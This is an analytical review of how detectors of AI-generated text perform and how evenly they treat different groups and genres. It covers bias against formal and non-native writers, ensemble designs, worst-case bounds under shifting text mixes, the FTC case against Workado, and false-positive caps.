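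Labelled formal human texts help too. Adding a few dozen to the frozen probe's training set removed its bias against those writers without reducing detection across generators. In a separate test of detectors, labelled essays lowered the share of formal essays flagged from 68% to 42% at a threshold that caught 90% of new AI text. Labelling only essays by learners of English raised that share to 72%. Smirnov classes this remedy as recalibration, which moves the harm to groups without labels. A school that has old essays from its own students could still benefit.

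Model size may also matter. A Llama-3-8B detector with LoRA additions flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold, but a stricter threshold reduced this to 16% while still catching 90% of AI texts. The evidence that nothing works is therefore strongest for small encoders tested on new generators and formal writing from new sources, without labelled examples of that writing.

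### Formal writers and non-native writers

No one seems to have published a reply to Smirnov yet, but several studies confirm that detectors often flag formal human writing as AI. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that one RoBERTa detector had a 76% false positive rate on academic text. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports a 17% false positive rate on human-written Wikipedia entries.

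The best-known evidence that detectors treat writers unequally comes from a 2023 experiment, recounted in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native writers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders, though adult exam candidates and 13-year-olds differ in more than their first language. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were also the most predictable, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

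Smirnov's detector gives a different ranking. At a threshold that caught 90% of familiar AI text, it flagged about 8% of formal native essays and 7% of scientific papers, but about 0.1% of exam essays by learners of English. Correcting the grammar in the learners' essays raised the essays' average AI score by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the effect on fluent native writing. In Liang's experiment, by contrast, asking ChatGPT to improve the vocabulary of its exam essays cut the share flagged from 61.3% to 11.6%.

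*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Learners tend to use a limited vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable, but they also make grammatical errors, which make it less predictable. Richer vocabulary and corrected grammar therefore push a detector's score in opposite directions.

The balance between the two can vary by language. In the English essays from 2023, average surprise was 2.5 for non-native writers and 2.99 for native ones. In Czech, which has more complex word forms and so more opportunities for error, it was 3.48 for non-native writers and 3.19 for native ones. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of Czech detector. A simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of native ones, a difference that could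 be due to chance. But it flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. It has no pre-trained encoder, so an inherited direction can't be the only reason detectors flag formal prose.

Professional editing provides a more direct test, because the author and content stay the same. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, took manuscripts by non-native writers from an English editing service and ran 13 detectors on the versions before and after a human editor's changes. For texts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates on the originals ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing had opposite effects on different detectors:

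| | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Another table in the paper gives somewhat different changes, such as a 13-point drop for MAGE, but the directions are the same for these detectors. The drop for MAGE, a trained classifier, fits poorly with Smirnov's account, because editing seems to have made the texts more predictable. Detectors based directly on predictability tended to give the edited texts higher AI scores. A trained detector can evidently learn to associate some kinds of polish with human writers.

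Park and colleagues included no AI texts, so Binoculars' near-zero false-positive rate doesn't show that it can detect AI writing. A detector that never flags anything would do equally well. At PAN, with a different threshold, Binoculars flagged 26% of human texts. Park and colleagues also included no native writers, so their study can't measure a gap between native and non-native writers.

Results from commercial detectors are the best evidence that the harm is avoidable. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* describes a test on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT, a third of them scientific. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and neither missed more than 0.7% of plainly generated AI texts. Zero errors on 165 scientific passages is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2%, but that is far below the rates for formal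 writing in Smirnov's tests. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors also had very low false positive rates on application essays, though GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

These results suggest that a detector's maker can avoid much of the harm with suitable training data. They don't refute Smirnov, because the companies may have trained on formal human writing and on text from the generators in the test. Without such data, a detector can perform consistently across generators but very unevenly across human writers, as Smirnov's frozen probe did. If Smirnov is right about the cause, this unevenness comes from the same signal that makes the detector work on new generators.

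## Ensembles that mix different kinds of detector, in English, Chinese and Arabic

If most trained detectors respond to the same signal, as Smirnov argues, similar encoders in an ensemble will tend to make the same mistakes. The obvious remedy is to add members that use other evidence, such as word frequencies or the probabilities a language model gives to a text. Ensembles of this kind won two Chinese competitions and led one subtask of PAN 2026. Where their designers report results by condition, the mixture's scores usually vary less across conditions than those of its strongest member, and its worst score is better. But one or two strong language models often account for most of the mixture's performance, and none of these teams compared its mixture with an equally strong ensemble of similar encoders. Detectors with very different designs can also share weaknesses, since the four CLIN33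 systems mostly did badly in the same genres.

### Three kinds of evidence in one score

Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, combined three members:

- A fine-tuned RoBERTa reads the text.
- A likelihood score compares the probability that GPT-2 gives the text with the probabilities it gives 20 slightly altered copies. AI text tends to lose more probability when someone alters it.
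- A random forest (a collection of decision trees) uses five measures of style, including vocabulary variety and variation in sentence length.

The ensemble's score is a weighted average. The team tried all 231 sets of weights in steps of 0.05 and kept the set with the best F1 on validation texts. RoBERTa typically received a weight of about 0.55, the likelihood score 0.30 and the style classifier 0.15.

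The AI texts in training came from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. These are the accuracies on AI text from different sources, with spreads calculated from them:

| | RoBERTa | Likelihood score | All three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.1% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4 | 87.5% | 85.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Paraphrased AI text | 73.1% | 75.5% | 87.3% |
| Spread, in points | 6.6 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

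On paraphrased text, the ensemble scores 14.2 points above RoBERTa and 11.8 points above the likelihood score, both large gains. The team reports the 14.2 points as the gain over the best single member, but the likelihood score does better than RoBERTa on this text.

RoBERTa and the likelihood score both do worst on paraphrased text, and their accuracies across the four sources have a correlation of 0.99. The mixture therefore probably became steadier because its members missed different texts within the same hard condition, not because they failed in different conditions. Its 87.3% is still surprisingly high. Three detectors that were each right 75% of the time, with unrelated errors, would reach only 84% by majority vote, though averaging graded scores can do better.

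The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In one table, RoBERTa catches 90.1% of all AI texts in the test, but averaging RoBERTa's results on GPT-4, Claude and paraphrased text, weighted by the number of texts, gives 84.5%.

The full ensemble produced fewer false positives than RoBERTa alone, flagging 5.8% of 1,000 scientific articles written by people, compared with 8.9%. Without the style classifier, the ensemble flagged 8.6%. The style classifier was the weakest member, with an overall accuracy of 78.5%, yet removing it raised the false positive rate more than removing either of the others. This is some evidence against Smirnov's claim that no ensemble escapes the bias against formal prose. However, the style classifier may partly have recognised the genre, because all the human test texts were scientific, while the prompts for the AI texts also asked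 for essays and stories.

Kristanto and colleagues also offer a general argument for mixing. They state that if detectors are not perfectly correlated and use different information, some weighting must have a lower variance than every member. This is not true in general. Suppose detector A's score has a standard deviation of σ_A, detector B's has a larger one, σ_B, and their correlation is *r*. Giving B some weight lowers the variance below A's only if

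*r* < σ_A / σ_B

If detector A has a standard deviation of 1 and detector B has a standard deviation of 3, adding B can make the result steadier only if their correlation is below 0.33. At a correlation of 0.5, any weight on B makes the result less steady than A alone. A noisy detector is therefore worth including only if it is weakly correlated with the others.

### Different classifiers, the same evidence

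The largest reported gains come from a much simpler ensemble. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* combines four conventional classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and XGBoost), which all receive the same 30 measurements of a text, such as readability and paragraph count. The paper describes the combining rule as an average of the classifiers' probabilities in one place and as a majority vote in another.

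One version of the ensemble learned from PAN's 2025 texts and another from the COLING texts. Both then faced Ghostbuster, a separate dataset. These are the F1 scores:

| | PAN-trained, single classifier | PAN-trained, all four | COLING-trained, single classifier | COLING-trained, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "WP" | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Reuters news | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Student essays | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
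| Spread | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The paper calls the "WP" texts Wikipedia articles and attributes their difficulty to encyclopaedic style. But it describes Ghostbuster as covering essays, news and creative writing. "WP" probably stands for "writing prompts", which would make these texts short stories.

A plain vote is unlikely to explain a rise in F1 from 0.60 to 0.93. If four classifiers were each right 60% of the time, with unrelated errors and ties broken at random, their vote would be right 65% of the time. For the vote to be right 93% of the time, each classifier would have to be right about 84% of the time. The comparison is rough because F1 isn't accuracy, but these classifiers should do worse than the calculation suggests. They all use the same 30 numbers, much as Bucharest's four classifiers at PAN all used the same frozen vector, so their errors are probably related.

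The choice of single classifier is a better explanation. The paper compares each ensemble with the member that did best on the benchmark it was trained on, which may not be the best member on Ghostbuster. For example, among the COLING-trained classifiers, logistic regression had the lowest F1 on COLING (0.755) but the highest on PAN (0.828). One of the unlisted classifiers may have scored well on Ghostbuster by itself.

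The threshold may also have contributed. A classifier with an F1 of 0.60, below the 0.67 obtained by labelling every text "AI" on balanced data, may be labelling too many AI texts as human. Averaging it with classifiers that are biased towards the "AI" label would raise F1 without adding much information. Some of these classifiers do have that bias. For example, the COLING-trained random forest flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI in the paper's error analysis. Its F1 there was still 0.81, compared with 0.77 for labelling every text "AI".

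### Ensembles with one dominant member

*EnsemJudge* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the ensemble that won the NLPCC conference's 2025 competition in detecting AI-generated Chinese text. Its 18 members include a rule about repeated punctuation, Binoculars, several versions of Fast-DetectGPT, and fine-tuned language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each member votes +1 or −1, and the votes are weighted according to features of the text, mainly its length.

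The next table gives macro F1 for the ensemble and three of its members. Two of the members are copies of the same Qwen model with LoRA additions, one trained in the standard way and the other on short passages.

| | Binoculars | Qwen, standard | Qwen, short texts | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Human and AI text mixed | 0.483 | 0.997 | 0.906 | 0.997 |
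| Paraphrased | 0.378 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| Perturbed | 0.344 | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| 64 characters | 0.836 | 0.454 | 0.947 | 0.959 |
| 128 characters | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| 256 characters | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| 512 characters | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Spread | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Retraining the standard Qwen model on short passages works better than adding Binoculars to it. The standard model is nearly perfect on altered text, where Binoculars fails, but it fails on 64-character texts. Binoculars does fairly well at that length, so the two detectors seem complementary. However, the retrained copy of Qwen scores 0.947 on the shortest texts, 11 points above Binoculars.

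The voting weights reflect this. For short texts, the retrained Qwen has a weight of 400, while the other 17 members have 390 combined. For very short texts, the others have 370, so they can't outvote it in either case. It can be overruled only on close calls, when the system uses a larger Qwen model to check whether the text looks like a back-translation.

The ensemble would keep most of its advantage without the other kinds of detector. Based on the scores in the table, using only the two Qwen models, with the short-text copy handling texts of 128 characters or less, would give an overall macro F1 of about 0.987, compared with 0.992 for the full ensemble and 0.957 for the best single model. Switching between the two models therefore accounts for about 3 of the 3.5 points gained, though this cut-off was chosen with the results already known. The other members help most on paraphrased text,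 where the ensemble beats both Qwen models by at least 2.8 points. Some of that help may come from GLM-4-9B, another fine-tuned language model, which scored 0.953 there, and some from a simple comparison of word frequencies, which scored 0.876.

*EVIL-Detect for NLPCC 2026 Shared Task 6* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the next year's competition, which uses weak members in a different way. The task was to classify texts as human-written, AI-generated, or human-written and then refined by a model. The system's main member, a fine-tuned Qwen model, estimates how much a model has edited a text on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training target is 0 for human texts and 1 for AI texts. For a refined text, the target depends on how much its character sequences differ from those of the human original.

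The system then divides this scale into three classes twice, using two different pairs of thresholds. If both pairs give the same label, the system keeps it. If they disagree, a second editing model decides between "human" and "refined", and nine votes decide between "refined" and "AI". Three of the votes come from likelihood comparisons, four from word statistics and two from editing scores. Apart from a few final rules, the other kinds of detector therefore affect only texts near a threshold.

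| F1 | Human | AI | Refined | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main member alone | 0.914 | 0.845 | 0.764 | 0.841 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.841 | 0.889 | 0.03 |

The full system is clearly more even across the classes, but it scores one point lower on human text. A version with only one pair of thresholds averaged 0.882 and kept human F1 at 0.915, so the last refinement slightly reduced performance on human text while improving results on the other two classes.

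This experiment doesn't isolate the value of combining different kinds of evidence, because the "main member alone" row drops all the helpers at once. One of those helpers is the second editing model, which is similar in kind to the main member but has more than twice as many weights. Some of the final rules may also not transfer, such as the one that treats raw HTML tags as a sign of AI because AI texts in the training data contained them.

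*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes the leading system in one subtask of Reasoning Trajectory Detection, a PAN 2026 task. The subtask was to decide whether a person or an AI had written a solution to a problem. All the training solutions were in mathematics, but 84% of the test solutions came from other fields, mostly business. The system gave each solution to two closely related Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training on the task. It used their label when they agreed and let a classifier using 30 measured features decide when they didn't, which makes the rule a majority vote of three.

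The system ranked first of nine teams with a macro F1 of 0.85, and the runner-up scored 0.83. The feature classifier alone had fallen from 0.89 in validation to 0.69 on the test. Condrey had also tried pairing two models from different developers, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, but they reached only 0.72, so the strength of the members mattered more here than how much they differed.

The agreement rule may have contributed little. Condrey gives no score for either Claude model alone and acknowledges that Opus may be the better classifier. The two models also made some of the same mistakes, as both tended to label short solutions AI-written. The paper doesn't break the result down by field, so we can't tell whether the system performed consistently across fields.

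### Whether trained and untrained detectors fail in different places

In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors individually on Chinese texts, and their results can be used to look for detectors that would combine well. They started from 5,000 human texts in five domains. Six language models continued, filled in, rewrote or recreated these texts, producing about 240,000 AI-assisted versions. Ten of the detectors needed no training on labelled texts, and seven were already-trained classifiers.

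The team concludes that trained detectors are less consistent across domains, citing an average interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) of 0.31, compared with 0.18 for untrained ones. But these figures seem to measure how much detectors differ from one another within a domain. Three of the seven trained detectors had average AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52, probably because they had learned from English text, and this widens the range. The spread across domains, calculated separately for each detector, averages 0.082 for trained detectors and 0.076 for untrained ones, a negligible difference.

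A designer can use the domain scores to check which detectors might complement one another. The last two rows of this table assume that a pair's AUROC is the average of its two detectors' AUROCs, as in the earlier invented example.

| AUROC | Law | Literature | News | Encyclopedia | Q&A | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDetect (untrained) | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
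| BLOOMZ-3B (trained) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Binoculars (untrained) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| SpecDetect and BLOOMZ-3B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| SpecDetect and Binoculars | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Whether a detector needed training doesn't reliably predict where it will fail. SpecDetect is the best untrained detector on average and BLOOMZ-3B is the best trained one. They work very differently, but both do worst on literature, so pairing them would barely change the spread. SpecDetect and Binoculars both rely on a language model's token probabilities, but Binoculars does best on literature. Pairing these two would halve SpecDetect's spread and raise the worst score from 0.68 to 0.73, but would lower average AUROC by 4 or 5 points.

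Yang and colleagues found that untrained detectors tended to gain and lose accuracy together as the type of AI assistance changed. They warn that detectors with different scoring formulas can still depend on the same evidence. The effect on trained detectors varied more. When a model deeply rewrote a human text instead of continuing its opening, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.63 for BLOOMZ-3B, but only from 0.83 to 0.80 for ReMoDetect, another trained detector.

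Detectors of the same kind can also fail differently if they are trained on different texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, a PAN-trained classifier missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. A COLING-trained classifier missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini texts. Its low miss rate on GPT-5.2 may be partly due to its tendency to label texts as AI, but that tendency can't explain why it did so much worse on Gemini. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, likewise found that a committee of trained detectors and a detector modelled on the PAN 2025 winner's recipe had nearly opposite blind spots.

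### Evenness that comes from the threshold

Combining different kinds of detector does not guarantee consistent performance across conditions. For PAN 2026's main detection task, Condrey combined a DeBERTa encoder, a classifier on 44 style features, and a linear classifier on word and character sequences. Condrey stacked their scores, then adjusted the resulting probabilities to match observed frequencies. The system came 7th with a mean score of 0.887, while the same configuration scored 0.979 on the previous year's test.

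The 2026 results range from 0.853 to 0.902 across different measures, such as AUROC and F1, on the same test. Condrey calls them "exceptionally balanced" because the range is narrow, but they don't show whether the detector performs equally well on essays, news and fiction.

Condrey's 11 submitted configurations show how much the final steps matter. All were built from the same trained members and differed only in which members they used and how they combined and adjusted the scores. One had an AUROC of 0.880, about 0.01 below the best configuration's, but its F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.90 for the best. It ranked texts almost as well but put many of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

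An Arabic ensemble shows the opposite error. In *REGLAT at AbjadGenEval*, Francies, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) combined two similar encoders, AraBERTv2 and BERT-base-arabic, in a weighted average. They added 16,678 examples from scientific abstracts to the training data and chose a threshold that favored recall. On the official test, recall was 0.980, precision 0.624, accuracy 0.695 and F1 0.763.

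As with Macko's scores at PAN, average recall this high leaves little room for variation between genres. With five genres of equal size, recall in the worst one would be at least 0.90. The team does not report results by genre, but it says the high recall came with "elevated false positives". Together, the four figures imply that about half the test texts were AI-written and that the ensemble flagged about 59% of the human-written ones. Its F1 is less than 10 points higher than that of a detector that labels every text "AI" on such a test.

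## When an even detector is worth more than a better average

The detector with the higher average accuracy is usually the better choice. If users know what mix of texts they will receive and how harmful each kind of error is, variation in accuracy across conditions doesn't matter. It matters when the mix can change, when writers can choose the condition in which the detector is weakest, or when a single threshold has to keep false positives low in every group. Even then, separate thresholds or a rule for declining to judge may help more than a steadier detector.

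### When only the average matters

Take two invented detectors and five genres, each supplying a fifth of the texts:

| | Error in each of genres 1–4 | Error in genre 5 | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 8% | 28% | 12% | 8 points |
| Detector B | 13% | 18% | 14% | 2 points |

B is much steadier, but on 1,000 texts it makes 140 errors and A makes 120. If every error is equally harmful, a user who picks B for its steadiness gets 20 more errors with no benefit.

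If genre *g* supplies a share *p*_g of the texts and the detector's error rate there is *e*_g, then

average error = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*₅*e*₅

This sum doesn't include the spread, even when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a missed AI text, the user counts each false positive 20 times, and the total is still a weighted average.

The choice is also easy when one detector has both the better average and the smaller spread, as Quaremba and colleagues' averaged probes did against a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Choosing the more even detector needs a separate justification only when its average accuracy is lower.

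### When the mix of texts can change

If genre 5 supplies a share *q* of the texts and the other four genres split the rest, A's average error is 8 + 20*q* percent and B's is 13 + 5*q* percent. They tie at 14.7% when *q* is one third, and B is better when *q* is larger. When *q* is one half, A misclassifies 18% of texts and B misclassifies 15.5%.

The same calculation works for the Dutch results at CLIN33, where the Utrecht ensemble had the smallest spread and Elsevier's system had the best average. If the share of poems grew while the other four genres kept equal shares, Utrecht's average would overtake Elsevier's only once poems made up 54% of the texts. For tweets, the threshold is 48%. Few users would face either mix, so Utrecht's smaller spread was rarely worth its lower average.

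These sums require a guess about which genre will grow. A user who has no idea can instead limit how far the mix might move and work out the worst result within that limit. Let *w*_g be the new share of genre *g*, and measure the move by the chi-squared distance:

ρ = (*w*₁ − *p*₁)²/*p*₁ + … + (*w*₅ − *p*₅)²/*p*₅

The average error changes by the sum of (*w*_g − *p*_g) × *e*_g over the genres. The changes in share add up to zero, so subtracting the old mean from every *e*_g leaves the sum the same:

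change = sum of (*w*_g − *p*_g) × (*e*_g − mean)

Each term is the product of (*w*_g − *p*_g)/√*p*_g and √*p*_g × (*e*_g − mean). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Here the first root is √ρ and the second is the spread, weighted by the old shares. Therefore

worst average error = mean + √ρ × spread

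The mix that produces this worst case raises each genre's share in proportion to how far its error lies above the mean.

When genre 5 grows from 20% to 33% of the texts, ρ is 1/9 and √ρ is 1/3. The formula gives 12 + 8/3 for A and 14 + 2/3 for B, so both come to 14.7%, as before. More generally, the steadier detector has the better worst case once √ρ exceeds the gap in means divided by the gap in spreads, which here is 2/6, or 1/3.

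The formula is exact only while the worst mix gives no genre a negative share. For A and B, this holds until genre 5 supplies all the texts, but for other detectors it can fail much sooner. Suppose B's developer eliminates its errors in genre 1. The mean drops to 11.4%, but the spread rises to 6 points because the error in genre 1 is now far lower than in the rest. At √ρ = 1, the formula gives a worst-case error of 17.4% for the improved detector and 16% for the original. The improved detector can't be worse, since its error is no higher in any genre. The formula overstates its worst case because the mix it assumes includes a negative share of genre 1. A large spread caused by one very low error is therefore no reason to reject a detector.

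The bound comes from distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that still work when the assumed probabilities are somewhat wrong. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derived it for reweighting individual training examples instead of genres. With *n* examples and their scaling of the distance, the added term is √(2ρ × variance / *n*). They used it to train classifiers that did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones, the same kind of trade-off as with Detector B.

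The right measure of unevenness can depend on how the user limits the shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, gives an approximation for small shifts that covers a family of distances. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the standard deviation is the right measure for smooth distances of this kind. But if the user limits only the total share of texts that may change genre, the worst shift moves them from the detector's best genre to its worst. The average error then rises by that share times the range, which is the difference in error rate between those two genres. A's range is 20 points and B's is 5, so their average errors are equal when 13% of texts move.

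All these bounds assume that the detector's error rate within each genre stays the same. They also don't cover a genre absent from the test, because its old share is zero and any new share makes ρ infinite.

### When writers choose the condition

Some people who want to pass off AI text as human can choose which genre to write in. Suppose all of A's and B's errors are missed AI texts. If every such writer moves to genre 5, A misses 28% of their texts and B misses 18%, and the averages across genres no longer matter. A loses its lead even if only one in six AI users, spread evenly over the genres, switches to genre 5, because that raises the genre's share of AI texts to one third.

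How much control a writer has over the conditions a detector faces depends on the setting. A student assigned an essay can't hand in a tweet, but can easily run the essay through a rewriting tool. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an old RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages in six genres and matching AI texts from each of four models. On ordinary AI text, Pangram missed at most 2% in any combination of genre and model, and GPTZero missed at most 7%. After the AI texts were rewritten with StealthGPT, a tool sold for evading detectors, Pangram still missed at most 5%, but GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. A buyer who expects evasion should give results on rewritten text far more weight than its share of ordinary text would suggest.

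A comparison of worst cases must also hold the false positive rate fixed, or the detector that always answers "AI" wins.

### When one threshold has to suit every group

A limit on false positives in every group can reverse a ranking by average, but mainly when the user has only one threshold. Suppose two more invented detectors produce scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the user will accept false positives on at most 1% of human texts in each of five genres:

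| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, human texts in genres 1–4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average score, human texts in genre 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Average score, AI texts | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Average AUROC | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| AI texts caught, one threshold | 57% | 75% |
| AI texts caught, separate thresholds | 82% | 75% |

C has a slightly better average AUROC. But it gives human texts in genre 5 higher scores, so its threshold has to be 3.33 to keep false positives there at 1%. That threshold is stricter than necessary in the other four genres, and C catches only 57% of AI texts. D gives human texts the same scores in every genre, so a threshold of 2.63 keeps false positives at 1% in all five. If the user can set a separate threshold for each genre, C is better.

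Evenness therefore matters most across differences that the user can't observe or shouldn't act on. A publisher can easily see a text's length and genre, but may not know whether the author's first language is English. Formality is another such difference when formal and informal writers hand in the same assignment, and Smirnov describes a bias against formal writers.

### What happens under a fixed threshold

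*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) measures the effect of using a single fixed threshold. It trains detectors on human and ChatGPT texts from one collection, sets each detector's threshold on held-out texts from that collection, and applies the same threshold to five domains of another collection, M4. Two of the detectors combine an encoder's vector with one built from 30 measured features, such as readability. The scores are below, along with spreads calculated from them. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that a detector labels correctly.

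| Balanced accuracy | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | arXiv | Peer reviews | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with features | 90.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.6 |
| DeBERTa with features | 74.5% | 79.5% | 90.2% | 74.7% | 93.0% | 82.4% | 7.8 |

DeBERTa has the better average, but BERT has the smaller spread. BERT would also have the better average if Wikipedia's share rose from 20% to just 23%, while a larger share of peer reviews would widen DeBERTa's lead. A user who knows which share will grow is better off choosing on that basis than by the spread. The half-point gap in averages is also too small to trust, because retraining a later version of the DeBERTa detector five times gave a standard deviation of 1 point.

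The false positive rates differ far more than these averages do. Across all of M4, the BERT version flagged 7% of human texts and the DeBERTa version flagged 31%. DeBERTa made up for this in balanced accuracy by catching more AI text, including 95% of the texts by Llama, compared with BERT's 13%. A school that wants to avoid false accusations could reasonably choose the BERT version, while someone building a spam filter could reasonably choose the DeBERTa version to catch more AI text.

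A detector's false positive rate can also vary widely between domains. Without the added features, BERT flagged none of the human peer reviews but 42% of the human arXiv texts, while RoBERTa flagged none of the arXiv texts but 52% of the Wikipedia ones. Both had balanced accuracies above 98% on ordinary question-and-answer text from their own training collection, so a user who saw only that result would not have expected these errors.

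The paper presents a tuned version of the DeBERTa detector as its most balanced. On a large outside collection, this version caught 88% of AI texts but also flagged 44% of human ones. It flagged 24% of 469,008 arXiv paragraphs from before 2022. Its false positive rate was also not very stable under retraining, averaging 20% over the five runs on M4 with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

### Workado's 98 percent

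A US case shows what can happen when a seller advertises a detector's accuracy on one kind of text to people who write another kind. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted against Workado, a company that sold an AI detector mainly to marketers and other writers. Workado claimed 98.3% accuracy and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

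According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis by training RoBERTa on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. They had also published results for non-academic text, where the best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught 53.2% of AI texts.

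The FTC's summaries blur the difference between those two numbers. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) more carefully describes the 53% as the result on AI-generated text. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model flagged only about 4% of the human texts, while a coin toss would flag half. The model was therefore not guessing, though it was poor at catching AI marketing copy.

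The bound for a shifting mix would not have helped Workado's customers, who needed a result on their own kind of text. The test behind the 98.3% included no marketing copy, so no spread calculated from that test could measure how the detector performs on it.

The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also post a description of that evidence on its website. The order sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require results by genre. A seller could presumably satisfy it with an honest average over a suitable mix of texts, even if the detector were very uneven.

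### A cap on false positives

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution begin with the highest false positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap. It then sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how many AI texts the detectors miss. This avoids comparing raw thresholds, since a score of 0.9 can mean different things in different products. The ranges below cover the four AI models:

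| AI texts missed | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's drop from 100% to under 3% reflects where the false positive cap is set and has little to do with how well it separates human and AI text. Its false positive rate is 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human texts apparently share its top scores with most of the AI texts. A small change in the cap can therefore make the detector useless, because no usable threshold gives a false positive rate between 0.71% and zero.

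The false-positive cap applies to all the passages together, and half of them are excerpts from novels, on which the commercial detectors rarely make mistakes. A cap of 0.5% allows about ten false positives in 1,992 texts. If all ten were among the 100 restaurant reviews, one reviewer in ten would be falsely accused and the detector would still meet the cap. The actual results were less extreme, but false positives did cluster in short texts. With thresholds tuned for each genre, Pangram flagged no novels or résumés, 0.75% of restaurant reviews, and 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words.

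An institution that wants to protect every group needs to cap the false positive rate for each one, and that takes more data. If a detector flags none of 100 human-written reviews, its true false positive rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 human texts from that group with no false positives. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, or one text in 10,000, but 1,992 texts are too few to check it, because a single false positive would already put the measured rate at five times the cap.

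### Separate thresholds

Setting a separate threshold for each genre or length can correct some of a detector's unevenness without changing the detector. It can also change which detector is best. *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 detectors on 9,600 texts from 11 domains, using either the best single threshold for each detector or the best threshold for each domain. With a single threshold, BiScope was right on 83% of texts and ImBD, another trained detector, on 73%. With a threshold for each domain, ImBD was right on 92% and BiScope on 89%. BiScope's more consistent scores were therefore an advantage only for a user who couldn't set a threshold for each domain.

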